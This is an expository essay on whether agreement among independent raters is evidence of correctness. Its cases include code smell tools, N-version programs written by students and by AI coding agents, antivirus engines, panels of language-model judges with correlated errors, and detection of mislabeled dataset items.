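| Tools compared | Files in common, average | After dividing scores by file length |
|---|---|---|
| Designite and SCC | 13.5 | 2.9 |
| Designite and Structure101 | 12.7 | 1.0 |
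| SCC and Structure101 | 10.6 | 1.3 |

Longer files contain more of almost everything these tools count, so the tools agreed largely because their counts all rose with file length. Most of the agreement disappeared when Lefever and colleagues corrected for length.

*Evaluating the Agreement among Technical Debt Measurement Tools* (Amanatidis, Mittas and colleagues, 2020) seems to contradict this. The researchers used CAST, Squore and SonarQube to estimate how long it would take to fix every problem in each file of 50 projects, and ranked the files by each tool's estimates. Agreement, measured by Kendall's W (1 means identical rankings), averaged 0.777 for Java projects, which they call strong, and 0.647 for JavaScript projects, which they call moderate.

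The agreement is weaker than these values suggest, because three unrelated rankings would have a W of about one third, not 0. The average correlation between two tools' rankings is (3W − 1)/2, or about 0.67 for Java and 0.47 for JavaScript. The total time needed to fix a file also tends to grow with its length, so this agreement may have the same cause as the agreement Lefever and colleagues found before their correction.

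Amanatidis and colleagues then built a benchmark from the files that all three tools rank near the top. With their usual cutoff, it contains about 7 percent of the files in a Java project and 4 percent in a JavaScript project. In the language-processing library OpenNLP, two tools agreed on 84 of 701 files, and all three agreed on 54. The researchers call the files that all three agree on "validated" and suggest training machine learning systems on them.

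But the only validation for this benchmark is the tools' agreement. A system trained on it would learn whatever the three tools have in common, including any tendency to flag long files. In the two-tool example, the five OpenNLP files that best fit the high-debt profile are all stemmers, which reduce words in languages such as Turkish and Hungarian to their roots. They are in a folder named after Snowball, a language whose compiler generates stemmers. If that compiler generated these files, programmers probably never edit them by hand, and their "debt" may not make any extra work for them.

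### Noisy tools or different questions?

Tools can disagree because they measure the same thing badly or because they measure different things. Lefever and colleagues found both causes. A line count larger than the whole file is a measurement error. Designite's complexity score, however, adds up the possible paths through each function in a file, while Structure101's counts the dependencies among those functions. A file can score high on one and low on the other without either tool being wrong.

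If several tools look for the same flaw, a tool that doesn't flag a file provides evidence that the file doesn't have it. But if one tool looks for cycles and another for complicated functions, the lack of a flag from the first is almost no evidence about the functions. Requiring a unanimous vote would then select only files with both problems, or files so long that they trigger every tool.

People don't provide a clear standard either. *Analysing Agreement Among Different Evaluators in God Class and Feature Envy Detection* found little agreement among tools, among people, or between the two. A God Class controls too much of a program, and Feature Envy is a function that works mostly with another class's data. Agreement is difficult partly because some well-known designs deliberately break the rule against Feature Envy, so a rater has to judge whether the exception applies.

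Raters with a low kappa can still be right when they agree, as the invented example in the first section showed. Researchers need evidence from a source other than the smell detectors to find out whether the detectors are right when they agree.

Lefever and colleagues looked for such evidence in each project's history. They counted how often developers changed each file, how often they fixed bugs in it, and how many lines these edits involved. File length correlated at 0.5 or higher with the number of changes in seven of the ten projects, and most of the tools' other measures did no better. After they corrected for length, only DV8's count of "modularity violations" still reached that level in at least five projects. These violations are cases where files often change together without any structural link between them.

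Lefever and colleagues conclude that tools need change history to find the files that take the most maintenance effort. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because DV8 calculates violations from the same commits used to measure that effort, and a file that rarely changes can't have many violations. They reply that a simple count of the other files that change along with each file did worse, which suggests that comparing history with structure adds something. They also note that violations correlate with bug fixes, but bug fixes are changes too. A better test would use violations from one period to predict maintenance effort in the next.

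If modularity violations do mark files that take extra work to maintain, PairSmell's tools all tend to miss the same kind of problem. They are unlikely to group two files that have no structural link, however often developers change them together.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, separately written programs vote on each output, as in the systems that Eckhardt and Lee modeled. Some engineers have proposed testing two such programs by comparing their outputs and assuming that any output they agree on is correct. Both practices rely on separate programs rarely failing on the same input.

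In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a version of the same program, part of a simulated anti-missile system that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

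Knight and Leveson next ran the programs on a million random inputs. For each input they compared 241 results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests, and counted any difference as a failure.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. At least three programs failed together on 704 inputs, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. A pair of programs, one from each university, failed together on 325 inputs, compared with an expected two.

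Voting and comparison would still have worked quite well. At most eight of the 27 programs failed on any input, so a majority of them would have been right every time. We can calculate from the published counts that a majority vote among three programs would fail, on average, on 37 inputs in a million, about a nineteenth as many as a single program. If failures were independent, it would fail on about one in a million. Comparing the outputs of two programs would expose, on average, at least 98 percent of one program's failures, compared with 99.95 percent if failures were independent.

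Some of the joint failures came from similar mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the points also lie on a line when the angle is 180 degrees. One program with this fault failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs.

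### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three former students argued that a better development process would have prevented these results. They objected that the programs were small student projects, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that Knight and Leveson had not imposed strict development methods. In a study by Avizienis and colleagues, six teams wrote a program in six languages. Of the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs, only one pair was identical.

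Around 1990, Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that identical faults are the wrong measure, because a voting system breaks down when programs fail on the same input, even if their faults differ. Many of the joint failures in their experiment came from faults that seemed unrelated. The six-language study had not reported how often programs failed together. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the teams less room to produce different designs.

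The reply also cites a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. Its results, too, were inconsistent with independent failures. On average, single programs failed on 0.6 percent of inputs, and groups of three on 0.02 percent. The experiment is the best answer to the charge that careless methods caused the original result, because one of the critics took part in it and its development method was close to the one the critics recommended.

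All of these experiments used students, so they don't show whether professionals would share fewer failures. Knight and Leveson suggest that professionals might make fewer random errors, but not necessarily fewer shared ones. In their experiment, a participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program with faults that made it fail on the same inputs as the program of a student with no such experience.

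Regulators expect a critical aircraft system to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that separately built programs fail independently at that level of reliability.

### Programs written by AI

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI systems that write, run and correct code. They used the original specification and tried 69 combinations of agent, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million further inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

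Most of the failing programs made the same geometry mistake. To meet the specification, a program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. The published figures imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs.

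Majority voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. We can use the 18 programs to divide the improvement into two parts.

| Average failures per million inputs | One program | Three programs, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| On the 419 shared inputs | 157 | 131 |
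| On all other inputs | 230 | Less than 1 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed almost all the separate failures, most of which came from one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. It did little about the shared mistake. That mistake appeared in 38 percent of the programs and still decided the vote in 31 percent of the groups. Using groups of five would lower the second figure only to 27 percent. Choosing a good agent would have worked better than voting, because none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed.

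Ron and colleagues also dispute Knight and Leveson's claim that none of the shared faults came from ambiguity in the specification. They found that the specification doesn't say how to measure certain angles, and that two reasonable methods can give different answers in borderline cases because of limited precision. In those cases, a "failure" may only mean that a program used a different method from the reference program.

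*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers many more tasks, though with models that are now well behind the best. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five languages. After programs that failed basic tests were discarded, 66 percent of pairs failed together significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. Some of this excess is probably due to differences in difficulty among the tests. The calculation assumes that all ordinary tests for a problem are equally hard, and Eckhardt and Lee showed that differences in difficulty are enough to produce joint failures.

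Voting among groups of five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent, less than half the gain that would have occurred if the programs had failed independently. Using different models helped much more than using different programming languages or prompts. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved 24 percent of the possible gain. The most reliable pairing of models reached 97 percent, slightly below the best single model at 98 percent.

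Programs that fail on different inputs can still share a mistake. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault of using overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's values were arranged. Counting joint failures would therefore understate how similar the models' reasoning was.

### Voting among static analysers

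Static analysers look for faults in code without running it. In the WordPress study described earlier, requiring a majority of five such tools to agree lost most of the detections.

*Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Smart Contracts* (2024) found a similar problem with smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. The best single tool, CSA, caught 72 percent of the vulnerabilities, while a majority vote of seven tools caught 6.9 percent. The vote improved precision, but only to 36.1 percent, so nearly two thirds of its flags were still false alarms.

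Requiring three flags worked well in the invented panel of four raters, where every rater looked for every flaw. The seven smart contract tools don't all check for the same flaws, so a flaw that only three of them can recognize will never get a majority. An engineer could instead count votes only from the tools that check for that type of flaw. Flags from two out of two relevant tools may be better evidence than flags from four out of seven.

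The study also tried accepting a flag from any of the three tools with the highest detection rates, and found that two of them, CSA and Securify2, complemented each other well. Similarly, in the code-reading experiment in the previous section, people using different methods missed different faults. These differences make an "any" rule effective, but they also mean that a majority of tools will rarely flag the same defect.

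### Antivirus engines that copy one another

VirusTotal checks a submitted file with about 70 antivirus engines from different companies and reports how many flag it. Researchers often use that number to label files as malicious or harmless. According to *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025), most papers set a minimum number of flags, but few set it as high as 40, which earlier work had shown to be ineffective.

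It is often better to label an app as malware when only a small minority of engines flag it. *Maat* (2020) compared thresholds on Android apps that people had labeled by hand. On the more recent apps, requiring three or four engines to agree gave more accurate labels than requiring one engine or half of them. *MH-1M* (2025) likewise reports that requiring more engines makes the labels more certain but misses much more malware. This fits the earlier calculation for raters that rarely raise false alarms, where a threshold well below half worked best.

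The best threshold also changes over time because engines keep updating their verdicts. In *Maat*, the accuracy of fixed thresholds shifted noticeably within four months, especially for recent apps.

Other evaluations judge the engines partly by the engines' own agreement. *Malicious Behavior Detection using Windows Audit Logs* (2015) reports that at least one of two engines detected 96 percent of malware, and at least one of three detected 98 percent. But unless a file's origin showed whether it was malware, the study counted it as malware only if at least 30 percent of all the engines flagged it. Malware that fewer engines flagged therefore didn't count against them, and the study acknowledges that its detection rates may be too optimistic.

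Unlike PairSmell's tools, antivirus engines can also agree because one company copies another's verdicts. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) reviews the evidence. Mohaisen and Alrawi noticed that many engines' results followed those of a leading product, and suspected copying or sharing. Later researchers looked at when engines changed their verdicts and found five groups of highly correlated engines. A further analysis modeled how engines influence one another and concluded that copying is widespread in the industry.

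The order of the verdicts can help show whether engines reached them independently. If two engines flag the same file on their first scan, they may have recognized the malware separately. If one engine repeatedly changes its verdict soon after another does, its later flags probably add little evidence. A file can therefore collect more flags over time without anyone learning anything new about it. Copying an accurate engine may still improve the copier's detection rate, so checking each engine separately wouldn't reveal the copying.

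One remedy is to count related engines as a single vote. *MalDICT* (2023) does this with a program called ClarAVy, which combines the engines' descriptions of what a malicious file does. By default, ClarAVy accepts a description of the file's behavior only if it gets five votes. *MalDICT* reports that agreement among at least five independent products produces very few false alarms. For rarer descriptions, such as which vulnerability the file exploits, ClarAVy accepts a single vote because a higher threshold would miss too many of them.

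If ten engines describe a file as ransomware but seven of them belong to one related group, ClarAVy would count those seven as one vote, for a total of four, and reject the description. It can correct only for publicly known relationships, so the engines of two companies that secretly share verdicts still get two votes.

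## How independent are language models as raters?

Voting among programs written by AI agents did little to correct the one mistake that 18 of them shared. Language models acting as raters can also share mistakes. Researchers who assemble panels of these models often expect their errors to differ because different companies build them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, published in May 2026, Guneet Kohli tested that expectation on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek.

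The main test used 1,000 items from the MNLI dataset. Each item is a pair of sentences, and the judge decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each item, and Kohli took their most common label as the right answer. The sample contained equal numbers of items with low, medium and high disagreement among labelers, so it was harder than a typical sample. On average, the judges were right on 67.5 percent of items.

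These are the nine judges from the earlier Kish formula example. Together they provided 2.18 effective votes (95 percent interval 2.07 to 2.31), and a panel of five already provided 1.96.

To measure how much this reduces accuracy, Kohli simulated a panel with the same error rates but independent errors. The simulation drew each judge's vote at random, based on how often that judge confused one label with another at each of the three levels of human disagreement, and took the majority. The next table shows the percentage of items that the simulated and real panels answered correctly. SNLI is the same task with different sentences. In AlphaNLI, judges choose which of two explanations fits a story better, and in RewardBench, they choose the better of two replies.

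| Dataset | Independent judges (simulated) | Actual majority vote | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 94.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| SNLI | 91.7 | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| AlphaNLI | 96.3 | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| RewardBench | 99.5 | 92.7 | 95.5 |

On the three language datasets, the real panel fell 22.0, 14.0 and 7.6 points short of the simulated one. On MNLI, it was only 0.2 points better than its best member, and on the other datasets it was worse.

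Kohli attributes 6.8 percent of the MNLI shortfall to some items being harder than others. That share is probably too low, because the simulation treats an item as hard only if people disagreed about it, and some items that people find easy may be hard for models. Sorting the items into ten levels instead of three also raised the share to 13.5 percent. The judges also shared a bias toward marking contradictions where people saw none. This bias accounts for about half of the wrong verdicts on the items that all nine judges got wrong.

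Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or making the answers more random made little difference, leaving the panel with 2.15 to 2.18 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering reduced this to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2 percent. Kohli estimates that ten people would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three language datasets, although this comparison may favor people because their own majority was used as the right answer.

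### What a unanimous verdict was worth

The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the MNLI items and right on 290 of those, or 90.9 percent. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right 63.1 percent of the time. Agreement was therefore informative, but much less so than it would be among independent judges. Kohli calculates that nine independent judges would be wrong on about 0.02 percent of their unanimous verdicts, compared with the actual 9.1 percent.

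Two independent judges would have been about as convincing as these nine. If each is right 67.5 percent of the time and otherwise picks either wrong label equally often, the label they agree on will be right 90 percent of the time.

Unanimity was also far more common than it would be among independent judges. If all items were equally hard, nine independent judges of this accuracy would all be right on about 3 percent of them, but the nine models were all right on 29 percent. An engineer who sees nine models agree on a third of a dataset could easily mistake this agreement for a sign of quality.

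Adding the other eight judges barely improved on the accuracy of the best judge, Qwen3-32B, but their agreement showed which of its answers were more reliable. Qwen3-32B was right on 718 of the 1,000 items, including the 290 where every judge was right. Its accuracy was 90.9 percent on the items where the judges were unanimous and 62.8 percent on the rest.

This panel would have raised 29 unanimous flags if someone had used it to look for errors in the human labels. All 29 count as false alarms here because the human majority is right by definition. But items on which people were closely divided may have no single right answer.

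### Better voting rules and more varied panels

On 94.9 percent of the MNLI items, at least one of the nine judges had the right answer, so in principle a better way of combining their votes could have closed the whole gap. Kohli tried several established methods, and none came close.

The Dawid-Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the judges' pattern of agreement, without using the correct answers. It closed 10.5 percent of the gap on AlphaNLI but did worse than a simple majority vote on MNLI. A likely reason is that the method gives more weight to judges who agree with the others, so it can overestimate the accuracy of judges who make the same errors.

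Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised accuracy on MNLI by only 0.2 points and made no difference on the other datasets, even though this method used the right answers to set the weights. The nine judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64 to 72 percent, which left little to gain by favoring some over others. A method borrowed from investment theory that gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap closed 20.6 percent of the gap on RewardBench, or about 1.4 points, but was less accurate than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

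Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven companies didn't help either. When Kohli tried this, the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Some of that decrease comes from having two fewer judges, but the average error correlation must also have risen, from 0.39 to about 0.44. Kohli attributes this to the best judges tending to fail on the same hard items. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two same-company pairs had correlations of about 0.44.

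In other panels, model family has made a bigger difference. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, used 21 judge configurations. The average error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, and adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Still, the 21 configurations provided only about 2.6 effective votes.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges on the same three language datasets and found 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They also compared the judges' votes with the split in a hundred people's labels. The 32 judges matched that split as well as two to four randomly chosen people would.

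Choosing judges for their differences may help a little. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges, then replaced one or two members with judges that ranked 15th or lower. The best replacements made the errors more varied and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, because the strong judges they replaced largely duplicated one another. But Li and colleagues searched thousands of possible panels and scored them on the same items, so some of the gain may be luck.

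### Do models make more similar errors as they improve?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, pairs did so 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

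More accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different developers. On Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, they were about 5.5 percentage points more likely to give the same wrong answer if one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher. Sharing a developer raised the likelihood by only 2.2 points.

Part of this has innocent explanations. The chance figures are based on the assumption that all wrong options are equally tempting, but people who write exam questions usually try to include a plausible mistake. Accurate models also fail on fewer questions, and those may be the ones with the most tempting wrong option. If the recorded answer to a question is wrong, two good models that both give the correct answer will count as sharing an error.

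Goel and colleagues use a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It extends error consistency, which counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if their answers differ. CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement and also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the chance that two independent models would give the same answer if each kept its average probability on the right answer and divided the rest evenly among the wrong ones. Suppose two models each give the right answer an average probability of 70 percent on questions with four options. Independent models would agree on the right answer 49 percent of the time and on a wrong answer 3 percent of the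 time, so expected agreement is 0.52. If observed agreement is 0.76, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. CAPA was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty doesn't explain most of the trend.

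CAPA covers every question, while Kim and colleagues' measure covers only those that both models missed, so the similar results are reassuring. But both studies compared stronger and weaker models available by early 2025 rather than following successive generations, and today's best models are far more capable than any they tested.

Shared errors also affect how models grade one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models, which were not shown the correct answers, grade answers from 39 models. The judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that when a judge used its own answers as the answer key, it overrated models less accurate than itself. This happened because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

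### Questions that every model gets wrong

These measures compare two models at a time, so they can't show how often every model on a panel fails on the same item. Chen's June 2026 study measures that directly, with newer models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The next table lists the earlier result for 67 models on mathematics problems with Chen's other results, some of which come from smaller groups of models. The intervals are wide because there were so few items that every model got wrong.

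| Task | Items that every model failed | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Programming | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Science, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |
| Science, free response | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

The two science rows use questions from the same graduate-level test, GPQA Diamond. Chen took 79 of the questions and removed the answer options, so the models had to produce their own answers. The number of questions that every model got wrong rose from 0 to 10, and average accuracy fell from 66 to 51 percent.

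Guessing explains much of the difference. If 52 models choose at random among four options, the chance that all of them are wrong is less than one in a million. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a large panel seem to have no shared blind spots, even on questions that none of the models can answer. The same problem affects checks of dataset labels, because most labels come from a short list and a correct vote may be a lucky guess.

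Some of the apparent failures may be grading errors. A program compared the mathematics answers with the recorded ones, and such programs can reject a correct answer written in a different form, as in the rope problem in the first section. Chen found that an earlier grading program had misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points, and regraded all the answers. A panel of five language models graded the free-response science answers, so errors those models share could affect the figure for those answers.

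### When one model agrees with itself

Researchers sometimes ask one model the same question many times and treat agreement among its answers as a sign of confidence. Such agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between models. Bay and Yearick showed that repeated sampling only reveals which answer a model gives most often, so fifty identical answers from one model still count as one rater's opinion.

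Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this mostly on the older GPT-4.1 models. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected 50 answers to each of their assigned questions from GPQA Diamond and a mathematics competition. In 77 percent of GPT-4.1's results on GPQA, at least 80 percent of the answers to a question matched. The matching answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases.

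The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent than GPT-4.1. It reached that level of agreement in 62 percent of the results, and when it did, it was wrong 36 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy on the same questions was still slightly higher, at 52 percent compared with 48 percent for GPT-4.1.

Some of the agreement was about the position of an answer rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options for 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content in every order for only 56 percent of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's did for 35 percent.

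Ding also gave 48 of the questions to three newer Claude models, ten times each. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, but 36 percent of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20 percent for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet and GPT-4.1 both failed on 14 questions and gave the same wrong answer to 10 of them, about twice as many as expected by chance. The samples are too small for precise comparisons, but the results are consistent with the larger studies of shared errors.

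On six questions, GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models disagreed with the recorded answer. For one, the recorded answer was B and every model chose D. The models may share a misconception, or the answer key may be wrong, and we can't tell which from their agreement.

### The case for panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) popularized using a panel of language models in place of one large judge. Its panel had three small models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each judge was given a reference answer and decided whether a model's answer to a question was correct. The panel then took a majority vote.

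On three sets of questions, the panel agreed with human judges better than GPT-4 did, at about one seventh of the cost. On the first set, its kappa with the human verdicts was 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4. Part of this gap came from the prompt, because telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.725.

Verga and colleagues report the score of each panel member, although Kohli writes that their study compared the panel with the average judge. The panel scored higher than the best of its three members on two of the sets, by 0.014 and 0.004, and slightly lower than Haiku on the third. These differences are small, but the panel did at least as well as a good judge without anyone having to know in advance which judge was good.

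The panel also reduced favoritism. Voting can remove this kind of error when only one judge has the preference. On a test of conversational ability, GPT-4 ranked another version of itself second, while human voters had ranked that version fourth. The panel's overall ranking was closer to the human one than GPT-4's or any single member's.

The task may also have suited a panel. All the judges were given the reference answer, so gaps in their knowledge mattered less. More of their errors were probably slips in comparing two texts, which different models are less likely to share.

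Some recent panels have done well too. The panel of 21 configurations in *SynthAVE* outperformed every individual judge, even with only 2.6 effective votes. Chen compared three answers from different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best model alone. The mixed group was more accurate by 2.7 points on average, and by 1.0 to 5.0 points depending on how the data were split. The error correlation was 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from one model. The advantage was smaller and not statistically significant on mathematics, where different models' errors were more alike.

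### Better than the average judge, worse than the best

A majority vote can be more accurate than the average judge but less accurate than the best one, even if the judges err independently. Suppose one judge is right 90 percent of the time and two others are right 70 percent of the time. Their majority is right 86.8 percent of the time, which is above their average of 76.7 percent but below the best judge. If all three were right 90 percent of the time, the majority would be right 97.2 percent of the time.

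The majority and the best judge usually give the same answer, so their difference in accuracy depends only on the items where they disagree. The majority vote is more accurate if it is right more often on those items. This is likely when the judges are about equally good and have different weaknesses. When the weaker judges share a misconception, they outvote the best judge on items that the best judge gets right.

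Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right 84.3 percent of the time, better than 11 of the models and worse than the other four. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote still got 19 more questions wrong than the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

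*Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, 2026) found the same pattern with three small models on four question sets. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers in each study.

| Study | Average model | Majority vote | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (MNLI) | 67.5 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| Manrique and colleagues | 74.6 | 84.3 | 90.5 |
| Kallem | 45.0 | 52.2 | 55.6 |

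The vote beat the average model by 4.5 to 9.7 points in all three studies. The same panel will look successful or pointless depending on whether a report compares it only with the average model or only with the best one.

Voting has often failed to beat the best judge in other studies too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared panels with their best members in seven settings, and the panel was not significantly more accurate in any of them. Chen tested all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On average, a group's majority vote was 2 points less accurate than its best member on a mix of easier tests and 10 points less accurate on a harder one.

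Kallem did beat the best single model by replacing the vote with a program trained on questions with known answers. The program used the similarity of the models' answers, their stated confidence and each model's past accuracy, and it reached 60.3 percent accuracy. Removing the similarity information from a simpler version of the program lowered its accuracy from 59.1 to 54.0 percent, below the best single model. Agreement was therefore useful, but the program had to learn from about 3,200 questions when to trust it.

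Finding the best judge also requires known answers. In the Colombian study, 305 labeled questions were enough to show that Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than every other model, but not to rank the next three. When nothing is known about the judges, a panel is a sensible choice, since a model picked at random from Manrique and colleagues' 15 had an 11 in 15 chance of doing worse than the vote. *JuryProbe* (2026) suggests checking a panel's verdicts against outside sources when its judges are likely to miss the same false claims.

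## When models agree that a dataset label is wrong, how often is it wrong?

Nobody has asked developers whether PairSmell's flags are right, but researchers have checked many flags on dataset labels. In studies that looked for errors already present in the data, between about a quarter and more than 90 percent of the flagged labels were wrong. In an older experiment with planted errors, the share was as low as 3 percent on one dataset. Much of this variation seems to come from how common wrong labels were and whether researchers checked every flag or only the strongest.

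### Majority and unanimity on planted errors

Brodley and Friedl (1999) compared the two voting rules in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*. They divided the training data into four parts, trained each of three programs on three of the parts, and had them classify the items in the fourth. They repeated this with each of the other parts held out, so that the programs classified every item. A program flagged an item if its answer differed from the recorded label. One program was a decision tree, one copied the label of the most similar item, and one gave each possible label a weighted score.

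Brodley and Friedl planted errors in five datasets to find out which flags were right. They randomly swapped labels between classes that people are likely to confuse, such as grassland and wooded grassland. The next table shows their results at the lowest noise level, where 1.4 to 5.5 percent of the labels were planted errors. The precision figures follow from their published counts.

| Dataset | Errors caught: majority | Errors caught: unanimity | Precision: majority | Precision: unanimity |
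|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land cover | 95% | 86% | 18% | 35% |
| Credit approval | 78% | 53% | 19% | 30% |
| Road images | 86% | 76% | 17% | 27% |
| Outdoor scenes | 95% | 90% | 36% | 69% |
| Fire severity | 92% | 73% | 3% | 4% |

Requiring unanimity raised precision on every dataset but never more than doubled it. In the land cover data, the three programs unanimously flagged 5.9 percent of the items counted as correctly labeled. If they had erred independently, at the rates they showed on separate test data, all three would have flagged only about 0.6 percent. The true precision may be somewhat higher than the table shows, because the original labels probably contained errors too, and the study counts flags on those errors as false alarms.

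Requiring unanimity leaves more bad labels in the data than requiring a majority. This got worse as Brodley and Friedl planted more errors, because the programs learned from the same labels they were checking. At the highest noise level in the land cover data, unanimity missed 66 percent of the errors and majority missed 37 percent. Brodley and Friedl recommend unanimity when data is scarce and majority when it is plentiful. In their experiments, losing good items usually did less harm than keeping bad ones.

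They also hoped that unanimity would protect unusual but correctly labeled items, because such an item is kept if even one program gets it right. Unanimity can fail to protect them, as it did with the fire data. Each item in that dataset is a day in part of Australia, labeled 1 if there was no fire and 2 to 8 for fires of increasing severity. Even before any errors were planted, the majority filter discarded about 95 percent of the days with fires, and unanimity also discarded far more sound items here than in any other dataset.

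A decision tree trained on the filtered fire data was nevertheless more accurate than one trained on all of it (70.6 percent versus 62.0). But about 70 percent of the days had no fire, so a program that never predicted fire would be about as accurate as the better tree. Better accuracy after cleaning is therefore weak evidence that the discarded labels were wrong.

### Language models against human labels

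Nahum and colleagues ran their panel on 160 items from each of four datasets. Experts checked every label the panel contradicted, so the panel's precision is the share of labels they found wrong divided by the share the panel contradicted.

| Dataset | Task | Panel contradicted the label | Label was wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
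| VitaminC | Fact-checking | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

Overall, about 46 percent of the flags were right. That share rose with the panel's confidence, which is the average probability it gave to its top answer. When the panel flagged a label with more than 95 percent confidence, the experts agreed that the label was wrong more than two thirds of the time.

At that level of confidence, the raters are nearly unanimous, since at most one of the sixteen combinations of model and prompt can favor the recorded label. Sixteen independent and reasonably accurate raters would almost never be wrong together, but these sixteen came from only four models.

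Precision also determines whether it is safe to change labels automatically. With two possible labels, reversing every flagged label improves the data only if more than half of the flags are right. Reversing all the labels that this panel contradicted would have corrected about 84 errors and introduced about 98. In a separate experiment on training data, Nahum and colleagues found that reversing only the labels flagged with high confidence improved a model trained on the data, and worked better than discarding those items.

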